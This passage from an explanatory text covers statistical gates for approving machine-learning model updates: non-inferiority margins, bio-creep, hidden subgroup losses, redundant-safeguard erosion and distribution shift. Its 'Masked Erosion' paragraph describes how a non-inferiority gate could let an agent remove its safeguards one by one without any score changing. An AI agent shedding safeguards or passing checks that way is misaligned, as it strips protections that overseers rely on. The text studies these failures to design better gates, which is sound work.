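Feng and colleagues also designed a policy that limits bad approvals relative to the number of "benchmarks", which are approved models that have proved superior to the previous benchmark. They did not divide by the number of approvals, because a developer could inflate that number by alternating between two models that are each acceptable relative to the other. TRUST counts approvals, so approving nine harmless near-copies would raise its level from 1% to 10% and make it easier for a harmful update to pass.

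Drug regulators have faced the same problem. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, they typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the standard drug's effect. If manufacturers compare each drug only with its predecessor, three generations could leave one eighth of the original effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about heart stents and valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the original placebo trials. The equivalent for model updates is to keep the original model as a comparator.

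Poor data can also help a bad treatment pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. Random labelling errors similarly make two models' accuracies look closer than they are. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a true accuracy loss of 1.2 points looks like a loss of just under one point.

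### What an average hides

An update can improve the average and still harm some patients. If accuracy rises by two points for 450 of 500 patients and falls by ten points for the other 50, the average rises by 0.8 points. A gate that tests only the average may approve this update, and the approval would not count as an error because the average did improve.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) cites measurements of agents that keep any change that raises their average score. The accepted changes broke between 2.5% and 43% of the tasks that the previous version had solved. In the paper's own experiment, a small language model rewrote one prompt for six types of mathematics problem. With gates that checked only the average, at least one type fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, a single change raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29%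 to 8%. None of the 13 losses was still visible in the final prompt, so an evaluation only at the end would have missed them.

TAME adds a check on every category, with a tolerance $\eta$. If the comparator is the starting version and every estimate is within $\bar\varepsilon$ of the truth, then the true score $s_c$ of each category $c$ satisfies

$$s_c(f_t)\ge s_c(f_0)-\eta-2\bar\varepsilon$$

for every version $f_t$ in use during the run. A stricter option replaces the starting score with the best score the category has reached. If the comparator is the version in use, a category can lose $\eta$ at each approval, which is bio-creep within a subgroup. In simulations where improving one category often harmed another, that comparator let a category fall more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs. With either fixed comparator, this happened in under 1%.

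Checking against the start reduced the average gain in the language-model experiment from 44 points to 37, though no category fell by more than 20 points. The guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. With 100 tasks per category, a gate that satisfied the guarantee's conditions accepted one change in 18,000 simulated runs.

A developer can build such requirements into a graphical gate by gatekeeping, which means testing the criteria in a fixed order, each at the update's full threshold, and rejecting the update at the first failure. The limit on false approvals still holds when criteria are added, but good updates are less likely to pass. An update with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

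Small subgroups make this much worse. If 50 of the 500 patients belong to one subgroup, the standard error of the AUC gain there is about 0.063 instead of 0.02. With a margin of 0.01 and a threshold of 10%, an update that performs exactly as well as the old model in that subgroup would have only a 13% chance of passing a non-inferiority test. The hospital needs more patients from that subgroup, a wider margin or a less ambitious claim.

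Some losses don't change any score. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies agents with redundant safeguards, where removing one has no visible effect as long as another still works. If results vary randomly, a greedy gate approves an equally good version almost half the time. A superiority test usually blocks it, because neither version wins more tasks. A non-inferiority test is meant to approve an equally good version, so it may let an agent remove its safeguards one by one until the last removal causes a failure.

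### When the patients or tasks change

All these error rates are defined for the population the test cases came from. The 500 admissions may represent last year's intensive care patients well, but the hospital may since have opened a trauma unit or changed how it treats low blood pressure. If an update is better for last year's patients but worse for this year's, approving it does not count as an error under any of these definitions.

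Collecting new data for each test does not fully solve this. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier online methods control their error rates only if the data distribution stays the same. In one 2019 simulation by Feng and colleagues, the ranking of the models changed over time, and updates that were worse on average sometimes looked better for a while. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original model would have had 77%. When performance changed but the ranking stayed the same, BAC still controlled its error rate.

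Refusing every update is also risky, because a model that never changes can become outdated. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes how regulators must choose between letting a system keep changing, which may create new risks after approval, and locking it, which gives up much of the benefit of learning from new data. A gate with an old test set can add to that loss by refusing updates that suit current patients but do slightly worse on past ones.

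Wu and colleagues warn that splitting time into periods, each with its own share of alpha, does not solve the problem by itself. The test cases in each period must still represent the patients the update will be used on. If the new trauma patients are younger and bleed more often than anyone in the test set, the hospital needs labelled cases from the trauma unit before it can tell whether an update works there.
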